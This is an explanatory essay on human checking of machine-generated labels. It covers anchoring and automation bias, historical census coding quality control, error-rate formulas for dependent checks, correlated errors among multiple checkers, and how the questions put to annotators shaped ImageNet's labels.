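# Human validation of automated predictions: what changes when a machine answers first and a person confirms or corrects

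## What changes when the machine answers first

In human validation of automated predictions, a model answers a question first and a person then confirms or corrects the answer, so the person checks an answer instead of producing one. Statistical offices use this method to assign codes to survey responses, and companies that build image and language models use it to label training data. Doctors do something similar when software marks a suspicious area on a scan. The usual reason for using it is cost, because checking an answer looks cheaper than working one out. People also tend to trust a label that someone has approved more than raw machine output.

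For example, a model might give 1,000 photographs a one-word label each and get 100 wrong. A person then sees each photograph with the model's label and either clicks "correct" or types another label. Nobody knows beforehand which labels are wrong. By the end, a person has approved or supplied every label. If that person clicked "correct" 1,000 times without looking, the labels would still be recorded as approved by a person, but all 100 errors would remain.

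Real projects follow the same outline. In *NightIQA*, Tian, Yi and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,769 night-time photographs labelled for faults such as blur and underexposure. Four models from different companies labelled each photograph, and Tian and colleagues kept a label only where at least three models agreed. Professional annotators then reviewed every image and corrected the mistakes they found. The paper describes the quality as "close to fully manual annotation at much lower cost". Whether a human check can support such a claim depends on what happens between the model's prediction and the stored label.

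### From prediction to stored label

The process has five steps: prediction, display, decision, storage and later use. The *first pass* is the model's prediction for an item that no person has judged yet. Annotation teams use *pre-annotation* to mean filling in machine labels across a dataset before annotators start work.

It is easy to overlook how an interface displays a prediction. It may show only the label, the label with a confidence score, or several candidates in order. In the photograph case, agreeing takes one click while disagreeing requires some typing, so agreeing is easier whatever the picture shows.

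The *checker* is the person who sees the prediction and must either let it stand (*confirmation*) or replace it with another answer (*correction*). Each photograph then has one of four outcomes.

| | Checker confirms | Checker corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction right (900 photographs) | The right label stands | *Overcorrection*: the checker changes a right label |
| Prediction wrong (100 photographs) | *Undercorrection*: the wrong label stands | The checker catches the error |

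The *catch rate* is the share of wrong predictions that the checker marks as wrong. A checker who catches 70 of 100 errors has a catch rate of 70% and an undercorrection rate of 30%. A checker may catch an error and still give a wrong answer, for example by rejecting "wolf" under a picture of a husky and typing "malamute".

These counts require a *reference standard*, the set of answers that scorers treat as true. The photograph example assumes one, but in practice somebody has to create it. At the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which codes written reports of workplace injuries, staff set aside 1,000 cases and had a panel of experts recode each one. Alexander Measure explains in *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* that the bureau could measure how often its software or its manual process was right only after this recoding.

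If a file keeps only the final label, a later user can't tell whether the checker confirmed the model's "husky" at a glance or typed "husky" after rejecting the model's answer. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) describes a dataset for teaching robots to handle objects in which each sample also keeps its annotation source, review status, correction history and any reason for rejection. With these records, a later user can count how often checkers disagreed with the model.

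The stored labels often become training data for the next model. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) describes this process in a Google collection of 9.2 million photographs. For about a tenth of the boxes around objects in the training images, a detector proposed the box and annotators accepted or rejected it. The team periodically retrained the detector on all the boxes accepted so far, including any that annotators had accepted by mistake.

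Labels can also serve as an answer key. Tian and colleagues used 953 of their photographs for training and drew a test from the other 816. GLM-4.5V, one of the four models that wrote the first-pass labels, was also tested. If it made an error that at least two of the other three shared, and the annotators didn't correct it, that error could count as a right answer. GLM-4.5V's average score was only about 71%, so any such advantage did not make the test easy.

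### What the checker has to answer

The same photograph can be shown to a person with different questions. "Is this a husky?" needs only a yes or no. "If it is not a husky, what is it?" requires the person to supply the correct label when the prediction is wrong. With a ranked list (husky, malamute, wolf, Samoyed), the person chooses a label, but the right one may be third on the list or missing from it. If the person is asked "What is this?" without having seen the prediction, the answer is a *blind label*.

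Andersen and Maalej (2023) make a similar distinction in *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop*, a catalogue of ten patterns. In "Thumbs Up or Down", a user confirms or overwrites a single prediction. In a "Recommendation System", an expert receives one suggestion or a list, sometimes with supporting evidence, and makes the decision. They warn that the second pattern does not scale well because a person still has to decide every case.

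Open Images used the narrowest question, asking annotators only whether a proposed class was present, because its image-level labels cover 19,794 classes, more than any annotator could learn and remember. Classifiers proposed the candidate labels. For crowd workers, the project took the majority of seven answers. For trained staff, it took three answers on difficult classes and one on easy classes. Each verified label became a positive or a negative, and every class that nobody had checked on a photograph stayed "unknown".

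In a *dependent check*, the checker can see the first answer. In an *independent check*, someone gives a second answer without seeing the first, and the two are then compared. The person with the 1,000 photographs does only dependent checks.

Two other arrangements are also often called "human in the loop". One, which Andersen and Maalej call "Active Moderation", sends people only the cases the model is unsure of. The injury survey works this way: the software's code is kept if its estimated probability clears a threshold, and otherwise a human code replaces it. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025), the software assigned between 72% and 89% of codes in survey year 2023, depending on the variable. If the photograph model's estimated probability cleared the threshold for 850 labels and 30 of those were wrong,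 nobody would see the 30 errors, however good the reviewer. *Measure accordingly* recommends holding back a sample of cases and reassessing it continually.

In the other arrangement, a person monitors a running process. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), reserves "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which a person validates or corrects before anything happens. It uses "human-on-the-loop" for systems that act by themselves while a person watches and can step in, as in fraud detection. In practice, the two differ when the person does nothing, because a photograph awaiting a click remains unfinished while a monitored transaction goes through. Approving an AI agent's proposed action resembles the photograph case in form, but a wrong approval can take effect at once.

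### From producer to inspector

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of how automation affects the person who remains, and it concerns monitoring. It discusses industrial plants and aircraft flight decks, where automatic controls handled normal operation and an operator stood by for trouble. Its central irony is that a more advanced control system may depend more on its operator. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These tasks are to watch that the automatic system works and to take over when it does not.

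Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Plants tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Labelling has nearly the same problem, because a click on "correct" shows that the checker reached the photograph but gives little evidence of how closely they looked at it.

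The half-hour limit carries over less well. A control room can run for a long time without a fault, whereas the checker of the 1,000 photographs encounters an error in about one of every ten and must respond to each photograph. This difference shrinks as models improve, and with one wrong label in 1,000, the checker's work would be much more like the operator's.

Bainbridge's second theme is lost practice. Manual skill deteriorates without use, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they retrieve it often. They also develop this kind of knowledge only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching does not replace it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations would not have their skills. A checker who has never labelled photographs unaided may likewise lack the skills that come from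 doing the task.

Recent evidence from medicine is mixed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a before-and-after study of colonoscopy. In examinations done without AI, the share that found an adenoma, a bowel growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors had used an AI aid routinely. Other changes over the same period could also explain the fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after use of such an aid. Among the less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the aid, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rates before and after using the aid did not differ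 significantly. The experienced doctors' rate changed little throughout.

Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial provides limited evidence about them. In both studies, doctors also kept searching for themselves while the software flagged possible finds. A checker who only reads suggested labels gets less practice, so the lack of decline in the Norwegian trial is weak reassurance for labelling work.

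Bainbridge's third theme is that automation takes away the easy parts of a job and can thereby make the difficult parts harder. This fits the injury survey, where people code the cases the software could not settle. It only partly fits the photograph case, because the checker there still reviews the easy items. The 100 wrong labels are mixed in, unmarked, with 900 right ones, and the checker has to notice them while correctly confirming most of the others.

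She thought one irony was more serious than the monitoring problem. An organisation installs the machine because it does the job better than the operator, then has the operator check its work. She asked how human judgement could settle which decision to accept if it was not good enough to make the decision. In the injury survey, for example, Measure reports that the software was more accurate than human coding on all five variables, judged against the expert panel's codes. Accuracy was 74.3% versus 68.3% for occupation, and 61.7% versus 52.2% for the event that caused the injury. Checking may still help, because a person who is less accurate overall may know things the model does not, and spotting a wrong code may be easier than finding the right one. Whether either is true depends on the task and has to be measured.

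Other parts of the 1983 paper are specific to process control. An operator needs an up-to-date mental picture of the plant, and manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build it. In an emergency, the operator may have only seconds to act. By contrast, a photograph does not change while the checker looks at it, and its label does not depend on the previous photograph. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they work without time pressure. Checkers could work that way unless their employer pays by the item or sets a quota.

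The change of role has since reached office work. In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) call it the "production-to-evaluation shift" and trace it to the problems Bainbridge described. Some programmers who worked with a code-writing assistant compared the job to proofreading, and some found errors harder to see in code they had not written. Something similar may happen when people label photographs. A person who hesitates between "husky" and "malamute" without seeing the machine's answer knows that the label is doubtful, while a person checking the machine's answer of "husky" sees no sign of doubt unless the interface adds a confidence score.

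### The argument for trusting a confirmed label

People who rely on confirmed labels seldom spell out why the confirmation should count. The reasoning has to run roughly like this:

1. The question put to the checker covers the ways in which the prediction can be wrong.
2. The checker has the time, skill and motive to examine the prediction.
3. The prediction does not itself sway the checker's judgement.
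4. The checker's own errors do not cancel the gain.

The conclusion is that a prediction is reliable because a person has confirmed it.

The premise that is easiest to miss is that the model was answering the right question. Suppose a photograph shows a husky on a sofa, the model labels it "dog", and the checker clicks "correct". The click is accurate, but if the owner of the photographs wanted the breed, or a list of everything in the picture, the check has not revealed that the model answered the wrong question.

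Time, skill and motive are more familiar requirements. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a similar list for people who supervise AI systems: the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. The photograph checker has the power, because typing a new label replaces the old one. But the checker may lack the knowledge to tell a husky from a malamute, or may lack the intention to do the job properly because not trying earns more.

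Dependent and independent checks differ most in whether the machine's answer can influence the checker. *Anchoring* is the pull of a first suggested answer on a later judgement, and *automation bias* means giving an automated output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. A checker who would have written "malamute" unprompted may agree with the model's label of "husky" after seeing it. The agreement then partly repeats the model's answer and is worth less as a second opinion. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists the belief that automation leaves human judgement unaffected as a flawed assumption.

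The same list includes the belief that a human and a machine together work better than either alone. The checker's own errors can cancel out the benefit of checking. Suppose the checker corrects 60 of the 100 wrong labels but also changes 60 of the 900 right labels to wrong ones. The file still contains 100 errors. Because right labels outnumber wrong ones nine to one, this happens even though the checker spoils only one right label in fifteen.

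The argument needs all four premises, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. An expert with unlimited time will not report a missing object if the only question is whether the dog is labeled correctly. A perfectly framed question helps little if the checker spends two seconds on each photograph. Skill and time together do not help much if seeing the label "husky" has already decided the checker's answer. A checker who catches most of the errors can still leave the file no better by changing right answers to wrong ones.

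Organisations may not check these premises before relying on them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 survey by Green of 41 government policies that required human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. That finding does not transfer directly to photographs, because a checker who can see the picture has far more to go on than an official reviewing a risk score. The premises may hold for common objects but fail for dog breeds within the same set of 1,000.

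## Checking with and without sight of the first answer

Statistical offices had to decide how far to trust a checked answer long before software gave the first answer. In a census, people describe their work in their own words, clerks called coders assign each description a numerical code from an official classification, and other clerks check the codes. From the 1960s to the 1980s, offices in Sweden, the United States and Britain measured how well this checking worked. Statistics Sweden and the US National Center for Health Statistics both largely stopped showing checkers the first code.

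### Two ways to check a code

Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, defined dependent and independent checks. In a dependent check, verifier B inspects coder A's code and changes it only if B thinks it is wrong. In an independent check, A and at least one other coder assign codes without seeing each other's, and a rule agreed beforehand determines which code goes into the file.

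The two checks also differ in who decides. A checker who sees the machine's label, "husky", under a photograph decides alone whether it stands. If the checker instead types "malamute" without having seen the machine's label, the project has two conflicting answers. If the photograph has only one right label, at least one answer is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which. The project then needs a rule for resolving the conflict, such as having a third person label the photograph.

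A check can be independent in this sense even if one person does all the work. In clinical trials, clerks who copy paper forms into a database often type each form twice and compare the two entries. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, which covers four trials of a drug against intestinal worms, calls double entry far superior to visual checking, even when the same clerk types both versions. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, a meta-analysis, found between 4 and 650 errors per 10,000 fields with single entry and between 4 and 33 with double entry. The two ranges come from different studies, so the method of entry may not explain the whole gap. Choosing an occupation code also requires much more judgement than copying a form.

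A second check that is meant to be independent can easily be influenced by the first. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out the double check more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most cases, what the first nurse said or did influenced the second nurse's review. These "primed" checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes how this happened on children's wards. The rules required two signatures, the nurses were short of time and colleagues, and some saw no point in recalculating a dose that had not changed for three shifts. Labelling software can prevent this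 influence by withholding the prediction until the person has answered.

### What the Swedish study measured

The 1965 Swedish census relied on dependent checks, and its planners had not considered any alternative. Results from the US Census Bureau led them to question the method, and Statistics Sweden tested it in 1967 in a study that Lyberg describes. The office sampled census forms that had already been checked. Three coders reputed to be especially skilled coded the sample again, each without seeing anyone else's codes. The reference standard was the code that at least two of them chose, or an expert's decision when all three differed. The study compared this standard with the original code and with the code that stood after the dependent check.

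The results for one of the four subsamples show how much the difficulty of the task mattered.

| | Relationship to head of household (one digit) | Industry (three digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases compared | 1,147 | 548 |
| Wrong before the check | 19 (1.7%) | 80 (14.6%) |
| Wrong after the check | 9 | 53 |
| Reduction in errors | 53% | 34% |

The check removed about half the errors from a variable that had few to begin with, but only a third of those in the industry code, which most needed checking. As a rule of thumb, Statistics Sweden assumed that checkers left 50% of wrong codes uncorrected. Lyberg attributed this to the first code's influence on the checker's judgement. People who update an existing list of addresses also tend to leave its mistakes in place.

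These reductions may understate the share of errors the checkers caught, because a checker may have replaced one wrong industry code with another or changed a code that was right. For the easy variable, only 9 codes were wrong after the check, so the checkers introduced errors into at most 9 of the 1,128 codes that were right beforehand, or 0.8%.

Harris, in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, reports a similar pattern at the US Census Bureau and the National Center for Health Statistics. In some studies, checkers who could see the first code agreed with up to 70% of the wrong ones, but they almost never changed a right code to a wrong one. Dependent checks worked better on simple items such as sex, age and place of birth than on medical coding, which takes long training.

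In the 1965 census, checking cost more than 20% as much as the original coding. Lyberg defended the expense because he believed the mere existence of quality control had a good psychological effect on everyone involved, though the study did not measure that effect. He accepted that some readers would call the checking a waste of money for such a modest reduction in errors.

### How far to trust the majority answer

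The Swedish figures depend on a reference standard that Lyberg doubted. All three skilled coders agreed on only 86% of the industry codes. When they split two to one, the study counted a clerk's code as an error if it matched the minority coder's, which Lyberg called "a dubious procedure". The original study therefore graded disagreements as "very serious" if all three skilled coders agreed on a different code from the clerk's, "serious" if the three had split and the clerk agreed with none of them, and "less serious" if the clerk agreed with the minority coder.

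Counting the less serious cases as errors probably makes the original coding look worse than it was. It also makes the check look less effective, because a checker who reasonably left a debatable code alone appears to have missed an error. Lyberg still thought the main finding held, since the reductions were far below 100%.

Skilled coders did not always agree with themselves either. When Statistics Sweden gave coders the same descriptions again after an interval, in some cases more than 10% of a coder's codes changed. It used some of these same coders to produce the "true" codes for its evaluations, which Lyberg found disturbing. *Multilingual hierarchical classification of job advertisements for job vacancy statistics* (2024) reports that pairs of experts agreed on the first digit of an occupation code for 86% of job advertisements, but on all six digits for only about 67%. According to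 *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), most job descriptions have no single objectively right code.

The 50% rule also comes from people checking other people's work. Clerks in one office share training and instructions, so a checker may find a colleague's mistake natural. A model's mistakes may be stranger and easier to spot, or more plausible and harder to spot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics moved its injury survey from human to machine coding within a few years. In 2014, software assigned 26% of the occupation codes and none of the codes for the other four variables. By 2018, it assigned an estimated 60% to 98% of codes, depending on the variable.

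While considering whether to show its human coders the software's suggestions, the bureau planned an experiment on how people respond to them. Kaplan (2021) wrote in the plan, *Note to Reviewer*, that very little research existed on the subject. Some participants would see the suggested codes before choosing, others would see them only afterwards and could then change their answers, and a control group would see none. A catch rate of 50% is a reasonable starting assumption for machine predictions, but each project has to measure its own.

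### What independent checks cost and what they miss

The 1960 US census used three-way independent checking, in which three people code each case independently. The code chosen by at least two of them stands, and a case where all three differ needs special treatment. Two-way checking, used in the 1970 censuses in Sweden and the United States, starts with two coders and brings in a third only when they disagree, because a third code cannot overturn two that match. In the Swedish industry codes, the three skilled coders agreed on 475 of 553 cases, so two-way checking would have needed a third coder in at most 78 cases, or 14%.

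Two-way checking still requires coding every case in full at least twice, while a dependent checker only has to glance at the existing code. The office also has to keep coders from seeing each other's work, and Statistics Sweden considered masking the first code, photocopying the forms and having coders write on separate sheets. Lyberg adds that independent checks disrupted the work more and that supervisors learned later that a coder's performance was slipping. Independent checks were too expensive for Statistics Sweden to use throughout the 1970 census, but by 1986 it had largely switched to them because they detected more errors and showed more clearly where the errors were.

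A model can give the first answer with almost no human effort, and software can easily hide that answer from the person checking it. Most of the work is in the check. Checking 1,000 photographs independently takes 1,000 blind labels, as many as if there were no model. This may give better labels than one person working alone, but it doesn't save the labor that the model was meant to save.

Checking only a sample avoids most of this work. At the National Center for Health Statistics, one coder coded a whole batch of medical records and two others independently coded a sample from it. If the first coder's error rate in the sample exceeded a limit, the centre had the whole batch recoded. Harris reports that in 1982 the centre moved from three-way to two-way checking and drew smaller samples, which cut the yearly resources for these checks by 75%. With the smaller samples, a batch with 10% of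 its codes wrong had a 30% chance of passing, up from almost none.

Harris also shows why the people who check a sample should not see the first code. Suppose a plan samples 90 codes and accepts the batch if the checker reports no more than seven errors. If 14% of the codes in the batch are wrong and the checker misses nothing, the batch has about a 5% chance of passing. If the checker misses half the errors, the batch appears to have an error rate of only 7%, and its chance of passing rises to 71%. Dependent checks therefore leave errors in the data and make the data look more accurate than they are.

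Agreement between blind coders is strong evidence that a code is right, but they sometimes agree on a wrong one. In a study of death records that Harris describes, a code was right 98.5% of the time when three coders had chosen it independently, and slightly less than 80% of the time when only two of the three had. Unanimous cases made up about 91% of those with a majority, so roughly two in five of the wrong majority codes were unanimous, and nothing in the file marks them as doubtful. In British tests that Lyberg cites, the agreed code was wrong at a similar rate, in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. A single expert judged those cases, but Lyberg thought that no one is certain to be right in complex coding.

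One cause of shared errors is a shared gap in knowledge. Lyberg repeats an example from an earlier memo by Harris. The coding rules for death certificates assign code 111 to a certain diagnosis, but a further instruction changes this to 123 if a second diagnosis also appears. Two coders who stop reading after the first rule will both write 111 and outvote a careful colleague who writes 123, who is then charged with an error. US health officials tested the hypothesis that poor coders harmed good coders' scores in this way and rejected it, but Lyberg thought such cases must still occur now and then.

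A person who labels blind can share a model's errors in a similar way, for instance when the model learned from labels that the person's own team produced. Earlier work with an AI system can also affect how many errors people share. In *Tool and Trainer*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. AI help during training made the novices more accurate, but it led to more shared errors than AI help during the diagnosis itself. In the second experiment, novices who had AI help with earlier cases later made fewer shared errors when working without it. Hiding the prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that two people's errors are unrelated.

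### Counting the errors that remain

A short formula gives the share of labels that are still wrong after a dependent check. It needs four quantities:

- e, the share of predictions that are wrong
- d, the catch rate
- c, the share of caught errors that the checker replaces with the right answer
- f, the overcorrection rate, meaning the share of right predictions that the checker changes to something wrong

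A wrong prediction ends up right only if the checker both catches it and supplies the right answer, which happens in a share dc of cases. The wrong predictions therefore leave behind errors equal to e(1 − dc). The right predictions make up 1 − e of the total, and the checker spoils a share f of them. Adding the two gives:

share still wrong = e(1 − dc) + (1 − e)f

Suppose a model mislabels 100 of 1,000 photographs, and a checker corrects half of these errors but changes 2% of the right labels to wrong ones. That leaves 50 errors and adds 18, so 68 labels are wrong after the check. If a better model mislabels only 20 photographs and the checker's rates stay the same, the checker misses 10 errors and adds about 20 by changing 2% of the 980 right labels. The file then contains about 30 errors, up from 20 before the check.

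The check breaks even when the errors it removes equal the errors it adds, that is, when edc = (1 − e)f. Solving for e gives:

break-even error rate = f / (f + dc)

With these numbers, the break-even rate is 0.02 / 0.52, or about 3.8%. If the model is wrong less often than that, the check introduces more errors than it fixes.

The result depends heavily on f. If the checker spoils only 0.2% of right labels instead of 2%, the break-even point falls to about 0.4%. The Swedish clerks must have spoiled very few right codes, because they roughly halved the errors even though only 1.7% of the easy codes were wrong to begin with. Had they spoiled 2% of the right codes, they would have added about 23 errors to the original 19. Checking an accurate model is therefore harmful only if checkers change right answers even slightly too often, and a team that counts only the errors its checkers catch will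 not notice the damage.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for a program that checks language models' chemistry against databases. It splits f into the chance of a false alarm and the chance that the false alarm leads to a wrong change. For molecular formulas, the models' error rate was 22%, the program caught 82% of the errors, and 97% of the repairs succeeded. From these rates, the formula predicts a final error rate of 4.5%, and the measured rate was about 4%. On physical constants, where the strongest models were already accurate, the check made their answers slightly worse. These results support the arithmetic but don't show what the rates would be for a human checker.

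The examples so far set c to 1, which is optimistic when the right answer is hard to find. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector flagged 540 of a language model's answers as suspect, and 473 of them were wrong. When the model tried the flagged questions again, it corrected only 58 of the wrong answers and made 50 of the 67 right ones wrong, for a net gain of 8 correct answers. A person who can tell that a dog is not a husky but can't name the breed has the same difficulty. Marking the label as unresolved would do less damage than guessing.

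### How likely a confirmed label is to be right

The same quantities give the chance that a label is right once the checker has confirmed it. In the example with 100 errors, the checker confirms 882 of the 900 right labels and 50 of the wrong ones. Of the 932 confirmed labels, 882 are right, which is 94.6%. In general:

chance that a confirmed label is right = (1 − e)(1 − f) / [(1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d)]

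Before the check, each label had a 90% chance of being right, so confirmation raises that chance by less than five percentage points. Most of a confirmed label's reliability in this example comes from the model. Readers learn little from being told that a person approved a label unless they also know the model's error rate and the share of errors the checker catches.

With the better model, which gets 20 photographs wrong, about 99% of the labels the checker confirmed are right, compared with 98% of all labels before the check. The check still made the file as a whole worse, because the checker changed about 30 labels and only 10 of those changes were right. A project that has kept the model's original labels can find the changed ones and send them to someone else.

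The number of corrections also doesn't reliably measure the model's accuracy. In the first example, the checker changes 68 labels, including 18 that were correct. A team that took this as the model's error rate would report 6.8% instead of 10%. If the checker had caught the same 50 errors but left every correct label alone, the estimate would be 5%. To find the catch rate, the team needs to know where some of the errors are, either from a sample of blind labels or from test items with known answers.

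### Who should go first

*An Overview of Quality Control Procedures in the Economic Area*, by Cevis and Peregoy, describes how checkers at the US Census Bureau in the early 1980s inspected industry codes with the first code in view. Under most of the bureau's plans, checkers were supposed to come from outside the production unit, or at least to be its most experienced and best qualified staff. Units often ignored this advice, partly because of pay. Data-entry clerks could earn bonuses for fast production but not for inspection, so their units rotated everyone through the checking.

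Lyberg argued for the opposite order, with the better coders coding first and the weaker ones checking. Suppose an office has two groups of coders of equal size, one that gets 10% of codes wrong and one that gets 20% wrong, and that either group would catch half of the errors in the work it checked. The final error rate would be 10% if the weaker group coded first and 5% if the better group did. Planners of both the 1965 and the 1970 Swedish censuses heard this suggestion, but Lyberg reports a "psychological resistance among management" to it.

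The example assumes that both groups catch errors equally well. Lyberg says that evaluation studies found a fairly stable catch rate, but he also writes that it depends on the checker's skill. His argument still holds if the groups differ somewhat in skill. If the weaker group catches 50% of errors, the better group would have to catch more than 75% for the traditional order to have the advantage. The example also leaves out overcorrection, in which a checker changes a right code to a wrong one. If the better coders never did this, the new order would lose its advantage once the weaker coders did it to more than about 5.6% of the right codes.

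The example also bears on Bainbridge's question of how people can usefully check a machine that does the job better than they do. In the injury survey, the software got about 26% of occupation codes wrong, fewer than the human coders did. Suppose a checker caught half of the software's errors and replaced 70% of those correctly. Checking would then reduce total errors as long as the checker wrongly changed fewer than about 12% of the correct codes. If the checker wrongly changed 2%, the error rate would fall to about 18%. These checking rates are assumptions, but they show that a checker who is less accurate than the software overall can still improve its output by correcting some of its mistakes and leaving most of its right answers alone.

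### Why five checkers may be worth less than five

Adding checkers raises the catch rate only if they don't all miss the same errors. Suppose five people see the same photograph with the same wrong label, each has a 30% chance of missing the error, and the project follows the majority. If their misses are independent, the chance that at least three of them miss the error is about 16%, roughly half the 30% for a single checker. But if all five always miss the same errors, the majority misses 30%, the same as a single checker.

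Real cases probably fall between these extremes. Suppose one in five wrong labels is so plausible that each checker has a 90% chance of missing it, such as "husky" on a photo of a malamute. Each checker misses the other, more obvious errors only 15% of the time. Any one checker still misses 30% of the errors overall. A majority vote of five misses about 22%, because it catches nearly all the obvious errors but almost none of the plausible ones. Adding more checkers will not bring the figure below 20%, because most people who see a plausible error will accept it.

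*Odds Law* (2026) proves this limit in general. If some circumstances push most of a group towards the wrong answer, majority voting gets those cases wrong however large the group becomes. The paper also gives a formula for the number of independent voters that a group of n is equivalent to, n / (1 + (n − 1)γ), where γ is the correlation between any two members' errors. γ is 0 when one member's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 when members always err together. In the photograph example, γ is about 0.43, so five checkers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. The 1.8 figure describes how much the split of votes varies from case to case, so it doesn't directly give how often the majority is wrong.

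Condorcet's jury theorem shows that a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided that each member is more likely to be right than wrong and votes independently. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) explains that a standard way to drop the assumption of independence is to add an outside "opinion leader" who influences every vote. The label under the photograph influences the checkers in the same way. In Open Images, for instance, the seven crowd workers who voted on a label had all seen the same machine-generated proposal. They may well have corrected many of one another's careless slips, but they were less likely to reject a wrong proposal that most people would find convincing.

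The clearest measurements of shared errors come from language models judging other models' output. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine such judges was worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when their vote was unanimous. Differences in model family, prompt style and training did not fully explain the shared errors. Human checkers may share fewer errors than these models do, so the numbers do not apply to them. But annotators shown the same suggestion can also agree because of it, and their agreement rate alone does not show whether they did.

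*JABER* (2026), a method for controlling the quality of labels made jointly by people and AI, allows for the possibility that judges agree because they share a bias, not because the label is right. A project with five checkers could distinguish between these explanations by asking other people to label some of the photographs whose labels all five confirmed, without seeing the existing labels.

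## Acceptable answers, best answers and missing answers

A catch rate counts only the kinds of error the checker is looking for, so the argument for trusting confirmed labels assumes that the checker was asked about the ways a prediction can be wrong. Clicking "correct" can mean at least three things: that a label is acceptable, that it is the best label, or that nothing is missing.

### One photograph, three questions

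Suppose a photograph shows a husky in the foreground, a ball beside it and a second husky half hidden behind a sofa. A model draws a box around the first dog and labels it "dog". If the project requires breeds, "dog" is acceptable but "husky" is the best label. The model has also left out the ball and the second dog.

| Model's output | Is it acceptable? | Is it the best label? | Is anything missing? |
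|---|---|---|---|
| One box, "dog" | Yes | No, "husky" is more exact | The ball and the second dog |
| One box, "husky" | Yes | Yes | The ball and the second dog |
| Two boxes, "husky" and "ball" | Yes | Yes | The second dog, if the project counts animals; nothing, if it only lists kinds of object |

Omissions are harder to check than wrong labels because the checker has nothing on the screen to reject. Suppose 1,000 photographs contain 1,500 objects, and a model draws 1,200 boxes, of which 1,140 are right. A checker who judges every box correctly deletes the 60 wrong ones, but the file still lacks boxes for 360 of the 1,500 objects, or 24%.

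*Precision* is the share of a model's marks that are right, and *recall* is the share of the real objects that it marks. In this example, the check raises precision from 95% to 100% and leaves recall at 76%. The earlier formula for the errors that remain after a dependent check also leaves out missed objects, because it counts only the model's predictions.

### The question behind ImageNet's labels

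ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers have long used to train and compare image classifiers. Its labels came from people who judged whether a proposed label was acceptable. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) explains that ImageNet's creators queried several search engines with the name and synonyms of each class, such as "whippet". Each photograph that stayed in the dataset kept the label of the query that found it, so the search result served as the first pass.

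Annotators on Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, then saw a description of the class and a grid of the photographs. They had been told to ignore clutter and selected every photograph that contained an object of that class. A photograph stayed in the dataset if a large enough majority selected it.

ImageNet's annotators never chose between labels, and they didn't know what the other classes were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and someone looking for one breed, unaware that the other 23 are on the list, may well accept any similar dog. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car", both of which look plausible until they are compared with the better label.

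### What changed when people compared labels

Tsipras and colleagues tested how much the question mattered, using 10,000 of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers usually use to score their models. They collected about 14 possible labels for each photograph from ten models and the original dataset, then asked annotators ImageNet's own question about each label separately. For nearly 40% of the photographs, annotators accepted some other label at least as often as the original one. Even when a photograph seemed to show a single object, they often accepted as many as ten classes.

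A new group of annotators saw the most popular labels for each photograph side by side. They chose one label for each object and identified the main object. They settled on far fewer labels, partly because they were told to choose one per object. But a checker who judges labels one at a time never has to make that choice.

Tsipras and colleagues also found that 2,156 of the photographs, more than a fifth, contained objects from at least two classes. In 650 of these, most annotators thought the main object was different from the one ImageNet's label named. For example, photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a soldier whose uniform is more prominent than the helmet.

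The study showed another weakness in asking only whether a label is acceptable. Annotators accepted the best models' predictions almost as often as ImageNet's own labels, even though ImageNet's scoring counted many of those predictions as errors. Some of these were probably valid labels for the same photograph. But when non-experts accept nearly everything a good model proposes, we can't use their answers to tell which of two good models is better.

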